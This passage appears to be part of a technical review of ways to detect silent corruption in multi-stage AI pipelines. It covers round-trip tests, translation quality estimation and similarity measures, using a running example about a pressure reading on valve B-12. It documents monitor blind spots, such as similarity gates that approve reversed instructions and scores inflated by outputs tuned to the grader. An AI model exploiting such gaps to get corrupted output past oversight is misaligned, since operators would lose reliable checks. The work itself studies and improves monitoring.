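The return instruction must also contain enough information to identify the original. In the team's small test of image editing, nine image models edited six photographs, and none scored above about 30 after 20 interactions. One task replaced chicken with salmon in a picture of food. No instruction to change it back can specify exactly how the original chicken looked, so even a perfect model would have to invent a new piece. The low scores may therefore reflect the tasks as much as the models, and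 they are not comparable with the scores for text.

As in translation, it is impossible to tell from a low score alone which of the two steps failed. In the Hacker News thread, the user woeirua guessed that most errors arose on the return step. The published scores can't be used to check this, because they cover only complete round trips. If woeirua is right, DELEGATE-52 overstates the damage in a pipeline that only runs forward.

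The score also measures only preservation, and Microsoft Research notes that it leaves out whether the model completed the task and whether a user would be satisfied. An operator has to examine t itself to know whether the forward edit was good. For the ledger, a program could check that the amounts in the separate files add up to the original total, which would often reveal a missing entry or a wrong amount without a return step. Finding the ticket among the meals would still require reading the entries.

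### Code that comes back as code

Programmers can use a description as the middle step of a round trip. Allamanis, Panthaplackel and Yin (2024), in *Unsupervised Evaluation of Code LLMs with Round-Trip Correctness*, asked a model to describe highlighted code, then rewrite the code from that description. The model had the surrounding file as context in both steps. If the new code does the same thing as the old, the description probably kept the important information. They also adapted the method to code editing.

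Code is easier to check than prose because a computer can run it. Suppose a program treats an invoice as overdue when `days > 30`. A model might rewrite this as `not days <= 30`, which looks different but gives the same answer for every number. Comparing the text could raise a false alarm that running both versions would avoid.

Suppose the model describes the rule as "at least 30 days old" and then writes `days >= 30`. The two versions differ by a single character and give the same result for an invoice that is 10 or 45 days old. Only a test with exactly 30 days exposes the mistake. A checker who runs the code no longer has to judge whether similar wordings mean the same thing, but does have to choose inputs that reveal a difference.

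The middle text can also be misleading. If a description quotes the original code, the model only has to copy it in the return step. A vague description may pass because a function name or a comment elsewhere in the file lets the model guess what the code should do. A programmer working from the description alone would not have those clues.

Other researchers have also chained such cycles. Min, Ding and colleagues introduced IdentityChain in 2023 to test whether code models are consistent with themselves, and Hong, Yu and You introduced ConsistencyChecker in 2025. Laban and colleagues, who chain cycles for documents, place their relay in the same line of work. Maveli, Vergari and Cohen (2026) also use invertibility to test how well models understand and execute code.

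A round trip can also go from a problem to its solution and back. *Independent Patch Verification for Coding Agents with a Bidirectional Reconstruct-and-Verify Framework* (2026) presents RETRACE, a system that checks code changes, or patches, written by AI agents. RETRACE first works out from the patch what problem it would solve, including the conditions under which the problem occurs and how the program behaves before and after the change. It then compares this reconstruction with the problem the user reported.

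The order matters because a reviewer who has just read the report may see in the patch what the report leads them to expect. Suppose a user reports that exporting a file fails when a customer's name contains an accent, and the agent's patch removes all accents from names. The export now works, so a reviewer might accept the patch. But a reconstruction based on the patch would describe a program meant to export names without accents, which the user didn't request.

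RETRACE also uses the record of the agent's work, which may include the agent's stated intentions. If those intentions conflict with the finished patch, the reconstruction follows the patch. This rule is sensible for other handoffs too, since the next stage has to work with what the previous one delivered.

### Stages that have no inverse

A summary leaves things out, so no instruction can recover the source from the summary alone. Deletions can't be reversed this way either, nor can open-ended requests with many acceptable results, such as making a recipe more appealing. Laban and colleagues excluded such tasks from DELEGATE-52 unless they could make them reversible.

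The researchers did this mainly by keeping a side record, a method they used in many of their tasks. For example, sorting the sections of a document destroys their original order, but a model can first write that order to a separate file and use the file to restore it.

An operator could extend it to summaries by having the stage produce both a summary and a list of what it left out. The return step receives both and tries to rebuild the source. For the technician's note about valve B-12, the result might be:

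- Summary: "Keep valve B-12 closed until the pressure test passes."
- Side record: "Left out: reading 4.2 bar, provisional."

Together, the stage's output and its side record contain the whole note. If the stage drops "provisional" from both, the rebuilt note will lack the word, and comparing it with the original can raise an alarm. The round trip can therefore distinguish recorded omissions from unrecorded ones. It doesn't show whether a recorded omission was acceptable, so a person or program has to compare the side record with the task's list of protected content.

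The side record must not contain a full copy of the source, because the return step could then ignore the summary and the test would be worthless. A smaller overlap can also hide an error. For example, if the summary contains only "pressure test recommended" but the side record contains the original prohibition, the return step will restore the prohibition and the round trip will pass, even though the crew will see only the summary. The monitor should therefore treat any protected item in the side record as a failure, whatever the reconstruction score. Laban and colleagues tested edits such as sorting and splitting, so their results do not show how reliably a model would keep this kind of record for a summary.

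Another option is to rebuild only the content that has to survive. The operator lists the protected fields and takes their values from the source. A separate model that has not seen the source then tries to fill in the same fields from the summary. The score is

number of protected fields recovered correctly / number of protected fields.

The summary above scores 3 out of 5 if the list contains the valve, the prohibition, the condition for lifting it, the reading and its status. If the crew needs only the first three, the summary scores 3 out of 3, and leaving out the reading does no harm.

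The model filling in the fields needs the option to answer "not stated". Otherwise it may use general knowledge to supply a likely condition, such as a pressure test, and make a bad summary look complete. The method also tests only the listed fields, so it would miss an invented date for the pressure test unless that date was a listed field.

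## Estimating quality without a reference

Quality estimation (QE), like a round trip, needs no reference, but it avoids the return step, which takes extra computation and adds errors of its own. A QE model receives a stage's input and output and predicts how good a person would find the output. Nearly all the research concerns translation, because people have graded machine translations in large numbers for years.

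Many of those grades come from WMT, the Conference on Machine Translation, which also runs a yearly competition for evaluation methods. *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an Italian sentence that means "We don't speak Italian" and a translation that reads "I don't speak Spanish!" A model that predicts scores might give this translation 25 out of 100, which shows that there is a problem but not whether it is a wrong name, a wrong number or a clumsy sentence. A model that detects error spans would mark the wrong words.

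### How a model learns to predict a score

Google's entry for score prediction in 2025 was MetricX-25, which Juraska, Domhan and colleagues (2025) describe in *MetricX-25 and GemSpanEval*. Its input is a single text that contains the source and the translation, names both languages and states which kind of human score to predict. A reference is optional. The model then works in three steps:

1. Gemma 3, an open multilingual language model with 12 billion parameters, turns each of the n tokens into a vector hᵢ, a list of numbers that also reflects the surrounding tokens. The team adapted Gemma so that it only encodes text and does not write any.
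2. The model averages the vectors: h̄ = (1/n) Σ hᵢ.
3. A regression head, which is a small final layer, turns the average into a score. In its simplest form this is q = w · h̄ + b, where training sets the weights w and the constant b.

Training adjusts the whole model to bring q closer to the human score y, for example by minimizing the sum of (q − y)². MetricX-25's developers first trained it on scores from 0 to 100 that mostly non-expert graders gave between 2015 and 2023, covering nearly 50 language pairs. They then trained it on an equal mixture of those scores and MQM scores from professional translators. They also added some synthetic bad translations, including translations with missing or extra content and fluent text unrelated to the source. In the second phase, some examples had a reference and others did not, so the same model can score translations with or without one.

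Leaving out the reference made little difference on data from 2024. For English-to-German translation, a version trained without references matched human judgments on 55.0% of comparisons between two translations of the same text, versus 55.7% for a version trained with references.

From this training, the model learns how much an error usually lowered a grade, not how much the error matters to a maintenance crew. A wrong digit changes only one or two tokens out of many, and the model will give the text a low score only if training has taught it to penalize that difference heavily.

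### Span detectors and prompted graders

xCOMET, an earlier model that researchers often use as a baseline, predicts an overall score and also labels each token of the translation as sound or as part of an error. Its largest version has 10.7 billion parameters. Google's GemSpanEval does the second job by writing. Juraska and colleagues trained the 27-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 on MQM annotations to produce a list of errors, each with the wrong words, a severity and a category. In one set of German translations, 21% of the marked spans occurred more than once in the text, so the model also writes enough neighbouring words to identify the right one. If "2.4" appears twice in a report, the context shows which reading is wrong.

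Span detectors usually report F1, the harmonic mean of precision P and recall R:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

Juraska and colleagues calculated precision and recall over characters, giving half credit for marking the right span with the wrong severity. On three language pairs from 2024, xCOMET with a reference averaged 20.5 out of 100, while GemSpanEval averaged 20.3 with a reference and 19.5 without. For Japanese into Chinese, removing the reference cut xCOMET's score from 24.9 to 14.3, but GemSpanEval's only from 25.3 to 24.7. Gemma without special training scored 28.4 on that pair, better than both. The team attributes this partly to differences in how people mark errors from year to year.

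Operators can also skip the training and prompt a general language model to grade the translation. GEMBA-v2 does this with GPT-4.1 mini, and TASER with OpenAI's reasoning model o3. *Pterodactyl* (Garland and Berger, 2026) prompts GPT-5.4 for a score without asking it to list or explain errors. An operator can change what such a grader checks by editing the prompt, whereas a regression model needs new training data.

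### Whole systems and single segments

The 2025 competition covered 16 language pairs, with about 20 translation systems for each. Fourteen pairs had human references, so the organisers could compare methods that used a reference with methods that did not. For whole systems, they measured how closely a method agreed with people about which of two systems was better and how certain the difference was. For single segments, which were often as long as a paragraph, they took two translations of the same text and checked whether the method and the human grader agreed on which was better, or agreed that they tied. The table shows how often the method and the grader agreed.

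| Method | What it receives besides the translation | Whole systems | Single segments |
|---|---|---|---|
| YiSi-1 | Reference | 0.791 | 0.558 |
| TASER, with reference | Source and reference | 0.846 | 0.549 |
| MetricX-25, with reference | Source and reference | 0.727 | 0.539 |
| GEMBA-v2 | Source | 0.811 | 0.533 |
| MetricX-25, without reference | Source | 0.681 | 0.524 |
| TASER, without reference | Source | 0.833 | 0.499 |
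| Sentinel-cand | Nothing | 0.572 | 0.494 |
| GPT-4.1, simple prompt | Source | 0.849 | 0.489 |
| CometKiwi (2022) | Source | 0.526 | 0.484 |

For whole systems, GPT-4.1 did as well without a reference as the best method that had one. For single segments, the best method was YiSi-1, an older one that compares the meaning of the translation with that of the reference. Lavie and colleagues cannot fully explain its success, but they note that the texts were longer and harder than in earlier years and the languages more varied. References also help only if they are good. YiSi-1's agreement on whole systems was 0.163 lower for language pairs with poor references than for pairs with good ones.

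One baseline for the segment scores is a model the organisers included that is given only the source text. It gives every translation of a text the same score, so it always predicts a tie. It was right 19.3% of the time, so people's scores tied in about 19% of the pairs. Picking a winner at random in each pair would be right in half of the rest, or about 40% of all pairs. The best reference-free method reached 53%. Claude 4 with a simple prompt reached only 35%, possibly because it gave the same round number to many translations that people could tell apart.

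Sentinel-cand receives only the translation, so it can't detect whether a 4.2 in the source became 2.4. On single segments it still did slightly better than GPT-4.1 and CometKiwi, which received both texts. A method can therefore do fairly well on this test by rating how good the output looks. That is a problem for using QE against silent corruption, because a corrupted record that passes every other check usually looks good.

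As with round trips, the segment results are more relevant to a monitor, which can't average out its errors. Even the segment test is easier than monitoring, because it compares translations of the same text. A monitor has only one translation of each text and must apply the same threshold to every text.

### Turning a score into an alarm

Lavie and colleagues tested how well score thresholds detect catastrophic translations, those that people graded below 10 out of 100. Many were in the wrong language, dialect or script. For Serbian, where some systems had used the Latin alphabet instead of Cyrillic, a second human grader found the catastrophic cases with an F1 of 86%, compared with 74% for GPT-4.1 and 51% for the reference-free MetricX-25. A program that checks the alphabet would catch the Serbian cases without any QE. For Egyptian Arabic, GPT-4.1 reached an F1 of 84%, but the model that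 saw only the source got 76%, mostly because catastrophic translations were so common. Lavie and colleagues chose each method's best threshold on the same data, so a threshold fixed in advance would probably do worse.

WMT (2026) added the task of finding segments that contain no errors, which is closer to what a monitor does. Graders saw three translations of a text at once and marked the errors in each before scoring it from 0 to 100. WMT explains that the references that year came from corrected machine translations or from synthetic generation and selection, so an advantage from having a reference may be smaller or harder to interpret than before. The organisers' findings, cited in *Hy-MT3* (2026), are subtitled "Compact open models are competitive quality evaluators".

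Pterodactyl was an entry for this task. Garland and Berger counted a segment in their development data as sound only if people had given it at least 85 and had marked no error. To choose a threshold they used the Matthews correlation coefficient,

MCC = (TP·TN − FP·FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)),

where TP and FP are correct and false alarms, and TN and FN are correct and mistaken passes. It runs from −1 to 1, and random guessing scores about 0. If 95% of outputs are sound, a detector that hardly ever raises an alarm is about 95% accurate, but its MCC can still be close to 0.

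Two of Garland and Berger's candidate systems separated good and bad translations about equally well, but one lost much more MCC when the threshold was slightly off. They preferred a system whose MCC stayed high over a wide range of thresholds to one with the highest peak MCC, because the new grading method might shift the best threshold. An operator has the same reason to prefer such a system, since an update to the translator or the grader can shift the scores.

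### Why a wrong reading can score 95

The benchmark by Skorobogat and colleagues, described earlier, used MQM penalties of 1, 5 and 25 points and a pass mark of 80. If scores start at 100, the score is

S = 100 − (minor errors + 5 × major errors + 25 × critical errors).

| Errors in the output | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|
| One major | 95 | Pass |
| Four major | 80 | Pass |
| Twenty minor | 80 | Pass |
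| One critical | 75 | Fail |

Suppose a translation of the technician's note changes 4.2 bar to 2.4 bar and gets everything else right. If the grader rates this as a major error, the translation scores 95 and goes to the crew. The full record from the earlier example has four errors: a changed reading, a claim that the reading is confirmed, an instruction to reopen the valve, and a test turned into a recommendation. If all four are major, the record scores 80 and still passes. It fails only if the grader rates at least one error as critical.

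The grader might not do so. *Is Human Annotation Necessary?* (Lyu, Song and Qu, 2026) gave its models a prompt that defines critical errors as those that inhibit comprehension, major errors as those that disrupt the flow but leave the meaning understandable, and minor errors as those that do neither. "2.4 bar" is easy to understand and doesn't disrupt the flow, so the prompt, taken literally, makes it a minor error, and the note scores 99. These definitions rate an error by its effect on the reader, but a crew needs to know its effect on the valve.

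Averaging hides the error further. If one sentence in a 50-sentence report scores 95 and the other 49 score 100, the average is 99.9. Even a critical error in one sentence lowers the average only to 99.5.

Raising the pass mark to 96 would catch a single major error, but it would also reject a text with five clumsy phrases. A better rule for silent corruption ignores the total and raises an alarm if any marked error touches protected content. If E is the set of marked errors and P the content that the task protects, the rule is

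alarm if E ∩ P is not empty.

Under this rule, an error marked on "2.4" stops the note, but five errors marked on clumsy phrases do not. An operator needs error spans to apply the rule, because a score of 95 could reflect either a wrong pressure reading or an awkward verb. *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (2026) describes a stricter version, in which a segment counts as error-free only if the system finds no errors.

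### How well span detectors find errors

The rule works only if the detector marks the error, and 2025 detectors missed most errors. GemSpanEval had the best average F1 in that year's competition, at 13.5%, with a precision of 27.7% and a recall of 10.9%. AIP, which used OpenAI's reasoning models, had a higher recall of 20.2% but a precision of 9.8%. A second human annotator scored 47.5%.

Human annotators also hardly agreed with each other for some languages. The second annotator's F1 was 93.4% for Maasai, where the first annotator had often marked the whole segment as wrong. It was only 12.3% for Chinese and 12.0% for Japanese, and AIP scored 8.9% and 10.1% on those two languages. Some of the low scores therefore reflect disagreement about what counts as an error and where it begins.

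Counting characters is also stricter than a monitor needs, since a mark on any part of "2.4 bar" would be enough to stop the note. But the task scores only marks on the translation, so a detector isn't penalized for missing a sentence the translator left out. The results are therefore weak evidence of how well detectors catch deletions, one of the most common kinds of drift.

Averaging scores across segments can also make a detector that rarely finds anything look good. Suppose 90 of 100 segments are sound and a detector never marks an error. If each sound segment left unmarked gets a perfect score, the detector averages 90% with a recall of zero. *Beyond Prompts* (2026) therefore pools the errors from all segments before calculating recall and precision, and reports both separately for severe errors. A monitor's operator should ask for the same figures.

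Xu, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric-as-Experts*, tried to raise recall by giving the detector more detailed descriptions of the errors to look for. The detector found more errors but also raised more false alarms. Their method therefore first predicts whether a translation contains an error, then starts with a short list of error types and extends it only for difficult cases. With Qwen3-8B, an open model, they reached a recall of nearly 70% and an F1 of 33.8% on Chinese-to-English translation. Those figures imply a precision of about 22%, meaning annotators had not marked almost four in five of the flagged words.

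Lyu and colleagues avoided the disagreement between annotators by training without human labels. For each translation, their model proposed 256 sets of error marks, and the program kept the set that agreed best with the others. They then trained the model on the kept sets and repeated the process. On annotations from 2024, the model had an F1 of 0.560 after two rounds of self-training, compared with 0.454 for a model trained on human labels in the same way. *North Small Translate* (2026) reports that training on human labels alone barely improved its model, possibly because the labels were inconsistent, so the team used marks from a stronger model instead.

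Self-training can reinforce errors that the model makes consistently. If the model overlooks a swapped digit in nearly all of its 256 attempts, the agreed answer is that the translation is sound, and the next round trains the model on that answer.

### Tests with planted errors

An operator who wants to protect pressure readings needs to know how often a detector catches a changed number. This rate can't be calculated directly from the WMT data because the marked errors have no categories. *In the Blind* (2026) reports 561,481 of these errors in the 2026 human evaluation, 49.1% of them major. Someone would have to pick out the errors in numbers, names and negations before calculating how many of each a detector finds.

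A challenge set can answer the question with less effort. Its makers plant one kind of error in sound translations, and WMT mixes their segments into the main test data for the competitors to score. The four sets from 2025 don't test for changed numbers, names or negations, or for omissions, so they give no detection rates for these errors. *CoDrift* comes closest to silent corruption. Its 3,326 items include translations that begin faithfully and then continue with fluent text that the source does not support. Lavie and colleagues report that well-known QE models, including CometKiwi and MetricX, often gave these translations high scores.

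This happened even though MetricX's developers use synthetic examples of fluent but unrelated translations. Such examples may not be enough, because a text that is wrong from the first word is easier to recognise than one that goes wrong halfway. An operator who trains a detector on crude errors should expect the same problem with subtle ones.

Another set, *GAMBIT+*, tests for false alarms. Each item has two translations that differ only in the grammatical gender of a person whose gender the source does not specify, so both should get the same score. All ten tested methods scored them differently on average. The gap was under 4% for some and over 100% for one. With a fixed threshold, such a method could pass a sentence with "the engineer" in the masculine and flag the same sentence with it in the feminine.

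Separate work on *critical error detection* looks for errors that change the meaning. *How Small Can You Go?* tests five models with fewer than two billion parameters on detecting these errors in English-to-German translation, with the aim of running the check on a phone or other small device. Garland and Berger built a rougher test for Northern Sámi, a language neither of them speaks. They damaged half of 2,000 segments by adding or removing random words, changing punctuation or inserting parts of the source.

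Operators can estimate a detector's recall from their own records. They can take several hundred checked outputs, change one protected item in each, such as a digit, a name, a "not" or a condition, and count the alarms for each kind of change. A detector that catches all of 100 planted digit swaps may still miss up to about 3% of such swaps in general. Recall on real errors may also be lower, because a model's own mistakes tend to fit the surrounding text better than random changes do.

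### Unfamiliar texts, long texts and tuned systems

Trained QE models do worse on languages and subjects that their training data barely cover. On a set of translations for 11 language pairs that include African languages, most methods had a rank correlation with human scores below 0.4. For Portuguese into Emakhuwa, it was about 0.1. MetricX-25 did no better there than chrF, a method from 2015 that counts character sequences shared with a reference. Trained models also tend to give low scores to all translations into a language if those in their training data were usually bad. A threshold set on German would flag too many sound translations into that language.

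A larger base model may help, but the evidence is limited. Garland and Berger could not determine whether newer models grade very rare languages better, so they entered one version that used GPT-5.4 throughout and another that switched to a newer model for Ladin, Ligurian and Northern Sámi. The 2025 texts were news, stories, social media posts and video transcripts, so they provide little evidence about maintenance notes in any language.

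Long texts are harder to score because most of the training data consists of single sentences. Earlier versions of MetricX also capped the penalty at 25, so a document with five major errors received the same score as one with twenty. MetricX-25 removes this cap. Another entry, SEGALE-QE, splits both texts into sentences, matches them up and gives the worst possible score to any sentence without a counterpart. These sentence scores should expose a missing paragraph, but the method then averages them. In a text of 50 sentences, the maximum penalty of 25 for one missing sentence adds only half a point to the average, so a monitor should use the sentence scores directly.

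Some errors appear only when distant passages are compared, such as a valve labeled B-12 on the first page and B-21 on the fourth. FACET checks fluency and accuracy segment by segment, then checks the whole document for consistency in a separate pass. If an inconsistency involves several places and has no single position in the text, FACET counts it in the score but leaves it out of the list of spans.

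A QE score also becomes less reliable once a translation system has used it as a target. Many systems produce several translations and keep the one with the best QE score, or use the score as a reward in training. Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues (2025) warn in *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* that automatic rankings may favour such systems.

Selecting the translation with the highest QE score favors translations that the QE model has overrated. Suppose a stage writes ten equally good translations and a QE model scores each with random noise that has a standard deviation of 5 points. The highest of the ten scores will be too high by 1.54 standard deviations on average, or nearly 8 points. If each translation's true score is 75, the selected one will score about 83 and pass a threshold of 80. When the same model then checks the handoff, it gives the translation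 the same inflated score.

Lavie and colleagues looked for this effect by removing translation systems that might have been tuned to a metric. The reference-free MetricX-25's agreement with human judgments of whole systems rose from 0.681 to 0.747, while GPT-4.1's hardly changed, from 0.849 to 0.840. But Sentinel-cand's rose even more, from 0.572 to 0.684, and few developers would tune a system to a diagnostic model that ignores the source. Some of the change may therefore come from the different mix of systems. Even so, the model that checks a handoff should not be one that helped to train the stage or choose its output.

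### What carries over to records and plans

A QE model trained on translations gives scores with no established meaning for a JSON record or a plan, because its training data includes no graded examples of them. MetricX-25, for instance, learned from synthetic examples to lower the score when content is missing, but the valve record leaves out most of the note's wording on purpose. The model could therefore score a correct record badly and one with the wrong pressure hardly any worse.

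A prompted grader is easier to adapt to a new task because the operator can rewrite its instructions, but evidence of its accuracy on the old task does not carry over to the new one. *Towards Diagnostic Feedback for Related Work Writing* (2026) applies span detection to the related work sections of scientific papers. The errors it covers involve things like citations and attribution, so the benchmark defines its own error types and does not use translation methods as direct baselines.

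For a pipeline stage, the operator would need new labels of this kind:

- Real inputs and outputs of the stage, with the list of content that the task protects.
- The exact words or values that are wrong, and for a deletion, the part of the input that is missing.
- A severity that reflects what the next stage or person might do because of the error.
- Many sound outputs, including ones that leave out unprotected details, so that the detector does not learn to flag every omission.

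The operator also has to calibrate the scores by finding out how often an output with a given score is wrong. If 20 of 400 checked records with scores between 90 and 95 contain an error in protected content, an output in that range has about a 5% risk of such an error. Isotonic regression estimates the risk across the whole scale by fitting a curve that never changes direction, so a better score never means a higher risk. A threshold taken from one grader can be meaningless for another. Lavie and colleagues used isotonic regression to interpret score differences between translation systems, with GPT-4.1 and Qwen2.5-7B grading translations from the same prompt. To be 80% confident that people would also see a significant difference, a user needed a gap of 6.1 points from GPT-4.1 but only 1.2 from Qwen2.5-7B.

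A QE model given only a stage's own input and output will score faithful copies of earlier errors highly, however well calibrated it is. If a summary has changed 4.2 bar to 2.4, a German translation of that summary with *2,4 bar* should get full marks.

More checks of the same kind do not help. If a chain has five stages and each check catches 80% of the errors made at its own stage, the check at the summary has an 80% chance of catching the changed reading, and the later checks have almost none. Five independent checks against the technician's note, each with the same 80% chance, would together catch it more than 99.9% of the time, but each would need access to the note.

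## Measuring whether two texts mean the same

Every round trip ends with a comparison, and so does every check of a handoff against its source. If the words differ, the monitor has to decide whether the meaning differs too. One text entails another if the truth of the one guarantees the truth of the other. "Valve B-12 failed its pressure test on Monday" entails "Valve B-12 has had a pressure test", but not the reverse. Texts A and B are equivalent if each entails the other:

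A ⊨ B and B ⊨ A.

This is too strict for most handoffs, because a summary is supposed to leave things out. Let s be the source, t a later output, and P(s) and P(t) the claims in each that concern protected content. The output has kept the meaning that the task needs if two conditions hold:

- No loss: t ⊨ P(s). The output entails every protected claim in the source.
- No addition: s ⊨ P(t). The source entails every claim the output makes about protected content.

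Leaving out the pressure reading breaks only the no-loss condition, and inventing a date for the pressure test breaks only the no-addition condition. Changing 4.2 bar to 2.4 breaks both, since neither figure follows from the other. Turning "must pass" into "recommended" counts as a loss, because a recommendation does not entail a requirement.

No program can reliably decide whether one text in ordinary language entails another, so every measure in use is an approximation. The simplest measures count shared words, and the most elaborate break each document into fields and compare the values.

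### Shared words

Token Jaccard divides the number of words that two texts share by the number of different words in both together:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|.

The table compares two sentences with "Valve B-12 must not be reopened until the pressure test passes".

| Sentence | Shared words | J |
|---|---|---|
| "Valve B-12 may be reopened before the pressure test passes" | 8 of 13 | 0.62 |
| "Keep B-12 shut unless it has passed its pressure test" | 3 of 18 | 0.17 |

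A reversed instruction scores far higher on Jaccard similarity to the original than a faithful restatement does, because people usually reverse an instruction by changing a word or two but restate it in new words. In the examples Frias (2026) wrote to test similarity checks in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, reversals had an average Jaccard score of about 0.72 with the original, and faithful restatements about 0.06.

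Jaccard also ignores word order, so "the crew warned the technician" and "the technician warned the crew" score 1. ROUGE-L would give them a lower score because it uses the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order. Edit distance counts turning 4.2 into 2.4 as two substitutions, no more than a spelling correction might need. *MindCopilot* (2026), a paper on people writing with AI, makes the same point about a temperature changing from 273 K to 298 K. It also says that ROUGE and BLEU treat "competitive" and "state-of-the-art" as nearly the same.

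Metrics that compare wording are less sensitive to mistakes in long documents. *Excision Score* (2025) gives the example of a model that replaces the wrong word in a text and leaves the one it should have replaced. As the unchanged text around the mistake grows, BLEU, ROUGE, METEOR, chrF and edit similarity all approach a perfect score.

### Embeddings and cosine similarity

An embedding model turns a whole text into one vector. Cosine similarity measures the angle θ between two such vectors:

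cos θ = (a · b) / (|a| |b|).

Vectors that point the same way score 1, and vectors at right angles score 0. Two texts can therefore score high without sharing words, which should help with "Keep B-12 shut". But the technician's note and the faulty record are both about a pressure test and reopening valve B-12, so they probably score high too.

Frias audited a drift guard from a working agent system. The guard raised an alarm if the cosine between an instruction and its rewrite fell below 0.60. It passed all 15 faithful rewrites, but also all 56 that changed the meaning. One of those changed "Withhold the study drug" to "Administer the study drug" and had a cosine of 0.96.

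A stricter threshold would not have repaired it. The broken rewrites scored between 0.83 and nearly 1, and the faithful ones between 0.87 and 0.99. To measure how well a score separates two such groups, Frias used AUROC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen faithful rewrite gets a higher score than a randomly chosen broken one. Guessing gives 0.5. The results on the two sets of examples were:

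| Change | First set | Second set |
|---|---|---|
| "Must" becomes "should" | 0.000 | 0.125 |
| A quantity or unit changes | 0.160 | 0.067 |
| Negation | 0.433 | 0.442 |
| A constraint disappears | 0.480 | 0.467 |

Values near zero mean the broken rewrites nearly always looked closer to the original than the faithful ones did. Weakened requirements and altered values, two of the most dangerous errors in the valve record, were the hardest to detect.

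Part of this comes from how people edit, not from what the vectors contain. When Frias compared reversals and paraphrases that shared the same number of words with the original, the two strongest of nine embedding set-ups separated them with an AUROC of 0.79 to 0.90, while the guard's own set-up remained close to chance. A pipeline can't match its inputs for word overlap, though, and the guard still did no better than chance with one of the strongest models. The evidence is also limited, because the matched comparison had ten pairs for each combination of meaning and overlap, one annotator labelled them, and the audit covered a single deployed guard.

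Other embedding models show the same weakness. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) gives an example in which changing "may be available" to "may very well be available" in a long sentence about research grants gave a cosine of 0.96, while negating the sentence gave 0.98. Further training may help, and *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (2025) describes a model trained on sets of sentences that differ in negation and hedging. An operator would still have to test such a model on text that somebody else wrote. One of Frias's attempted repairs combined cosine with word overlap. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on broken and on faithful rewrites, was 0.75 on one set of examples but 0.53 on the other, which came from a separate writing session.

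Embedding models have particular trouble with numbers. Deng, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing the Numeracy Gap*, gave 13 of them questions such as "Who owns over 15% of the company?" and two answers that differed only in a number, such as a 20% stake and a 5% stake. The right answer had the higher cosine similarity to the question in 54% of cases on average, compared with 50% for guessing. Accuracy averaged around 62% for numbers like 0.8 and 50% for four-digit integers. The best single result was 74%.

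Opitz and Michail (2026), in *Embedding Models Measure in Peculiar Ways*, tested 24 models on lengths, weights, volumes and times. Given a measurement and two others to compare with it, the models placed the physically closer one nearer 68% of the time on average, and the best model did so 75% of the time. In both models that the paper examines in detail, "2.5 metres" was closer to "7.5 metres" than to "3 metres", apparently because the strings look alike. Newer and larger models had no clear advantage. To check whether the vectors contained information that cosine similarity obscured, Opitz and Michail also trained a small regression to weight the parts of each vector differently, but this only slightly improved agreement with the physical distances. The two readings in the valve example contain the same characters in a different order, so a measure that depends on what a number looks like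 is poorly suited to telling them apart.

### Matching token by token

BERTScore keeps a separate vector for each token instead of one for the whole text. Each vector reflects the token's context, so "seal" near "valve" differs from "seal" near "beach". For an output with n tokens xᵢ and a reference with m tokens yⱼ, it calculates a precision P and a recall R:

P = (1/n) Σᵢ maxⱼ cos(xᵢ, yⱼ),
R = (1/m) Σⱼ maxᵢ cos(xᵢ, yⱼ).

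The score is the F1 of P and R. P falls if the output contains words without a counterpart in the reference, and R falls if the reference contains words without a counterpart in the output. In the valve note, "2.4" would match "4.2", another number in the same position, and nearly every other token would match itself. Any remaining difference between the two numbers would therefore barely change the average over all tokens.

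*MedMeta* (2026) shows how insensitive BERTScore can be to changes in meaning. Its models wrote conclusions from medical studies, and in one condition they worked from negated evidence. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the average score against the published conclusion fell from 0.855 with the right evidence to 0.845 with the negated evidence. For the other five set-ups, the average stayed the same or rose slightly.

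Baral (2026), in *LexFlip*, built a test that puts embeddings, BERTScore and other measures on one scale. It contains 373 sentences from two Quebec statutes, each with one small edit that changes its legal force. For instance, *doit* (must) becomes *peut* (may), "before" becomes "after", or an amount grows tenfold. On average, the edited sentence still has a Jaccard score of 0.93 with the original. If m is the measure, s the sentence, s′ the edited version and u an unrelated sentence, the test calculates

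margin = (m(s, s) − m(s, s′)) / (m(s, s) − m(s, u)).

A margin of 1 means that the edited sentence scores the same as an unrelated one, and 0 means that the edit doesn't change the score. Token Jaccard had a margin of 0.079, four embedding models had margins of 0.024 to 0.039, and three versions of BERTScore had margins of 0.022 to 0.035. The embedding models and BERTScore versions ranked the unedited sentence above the edited one every time, but the difference was too small for a threshold to be useful.

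### Entailment in both directions

A natural language inference (NLI) model estimates entailment directly. Given a premise and a hypothesis, it returns the probabilities that the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it, or does neither. To test equivalence, a program runs the model in both directions and takes the lower of the two entailment probabilities. With the technician's note as the premise and "Valve B-12 may be reopened now" as the hypothesis, a good model should assign the highest probability to contradiction. An operator would have to turn the JSON record into sentences first, because these models are trained on sentence pairs.

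In Baral's test, two-way entailment had a margin of 0.670, far larger than the embedding models' margins. But it gave identical sentences an average entailment probability of only 0.78, so requiring a near-perfect score for identical texts would have ruled out the most sensitive measure. Baral also warns that the edits resemble the contrasts in NLI training data, so the model may have responded to a familiar kind of edit instead of its legal effect.

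The test contains no harmless paraphrases, so a measure that scored any rewording as a large change would also do well on it. Frias's examples do include faithful rewrites, and an NLI model's AUROC on them was 0.83 for one set and 0.53 for the separately written set. With so few examples, the true value for the second set could be anywhere from 0.36 to 0.71. NLI models therefore seem to detect a changed "must", but it is uncertain how often they also flag a harmless rewording.

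Running the two directions separately is also useful because they fail for different reasons. Cao and Dou (2026), in *Tracking and Limiting Unsupported Claim Propagation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, use this difference to sort changes into five classes. Their program first checks whether the output contradicts the original claim. If it doesn't, the two entailment results determine the class. The last column of the table below applies the rule to "Valve B-12 must not be reopened until the pressure test passes".

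| Output entails original | Original entails output | Class | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Equivalent | "Keep B-12 shut unless it has passed its pressure test" |
| Yes | No | Expanded | The original plus "The test is on Monday" |
| No | Yes | Contracted | "Reopening valve B-12 depends on a test" |
| No | No | Drifted or lost | "The crew cleaned valve B-12" |

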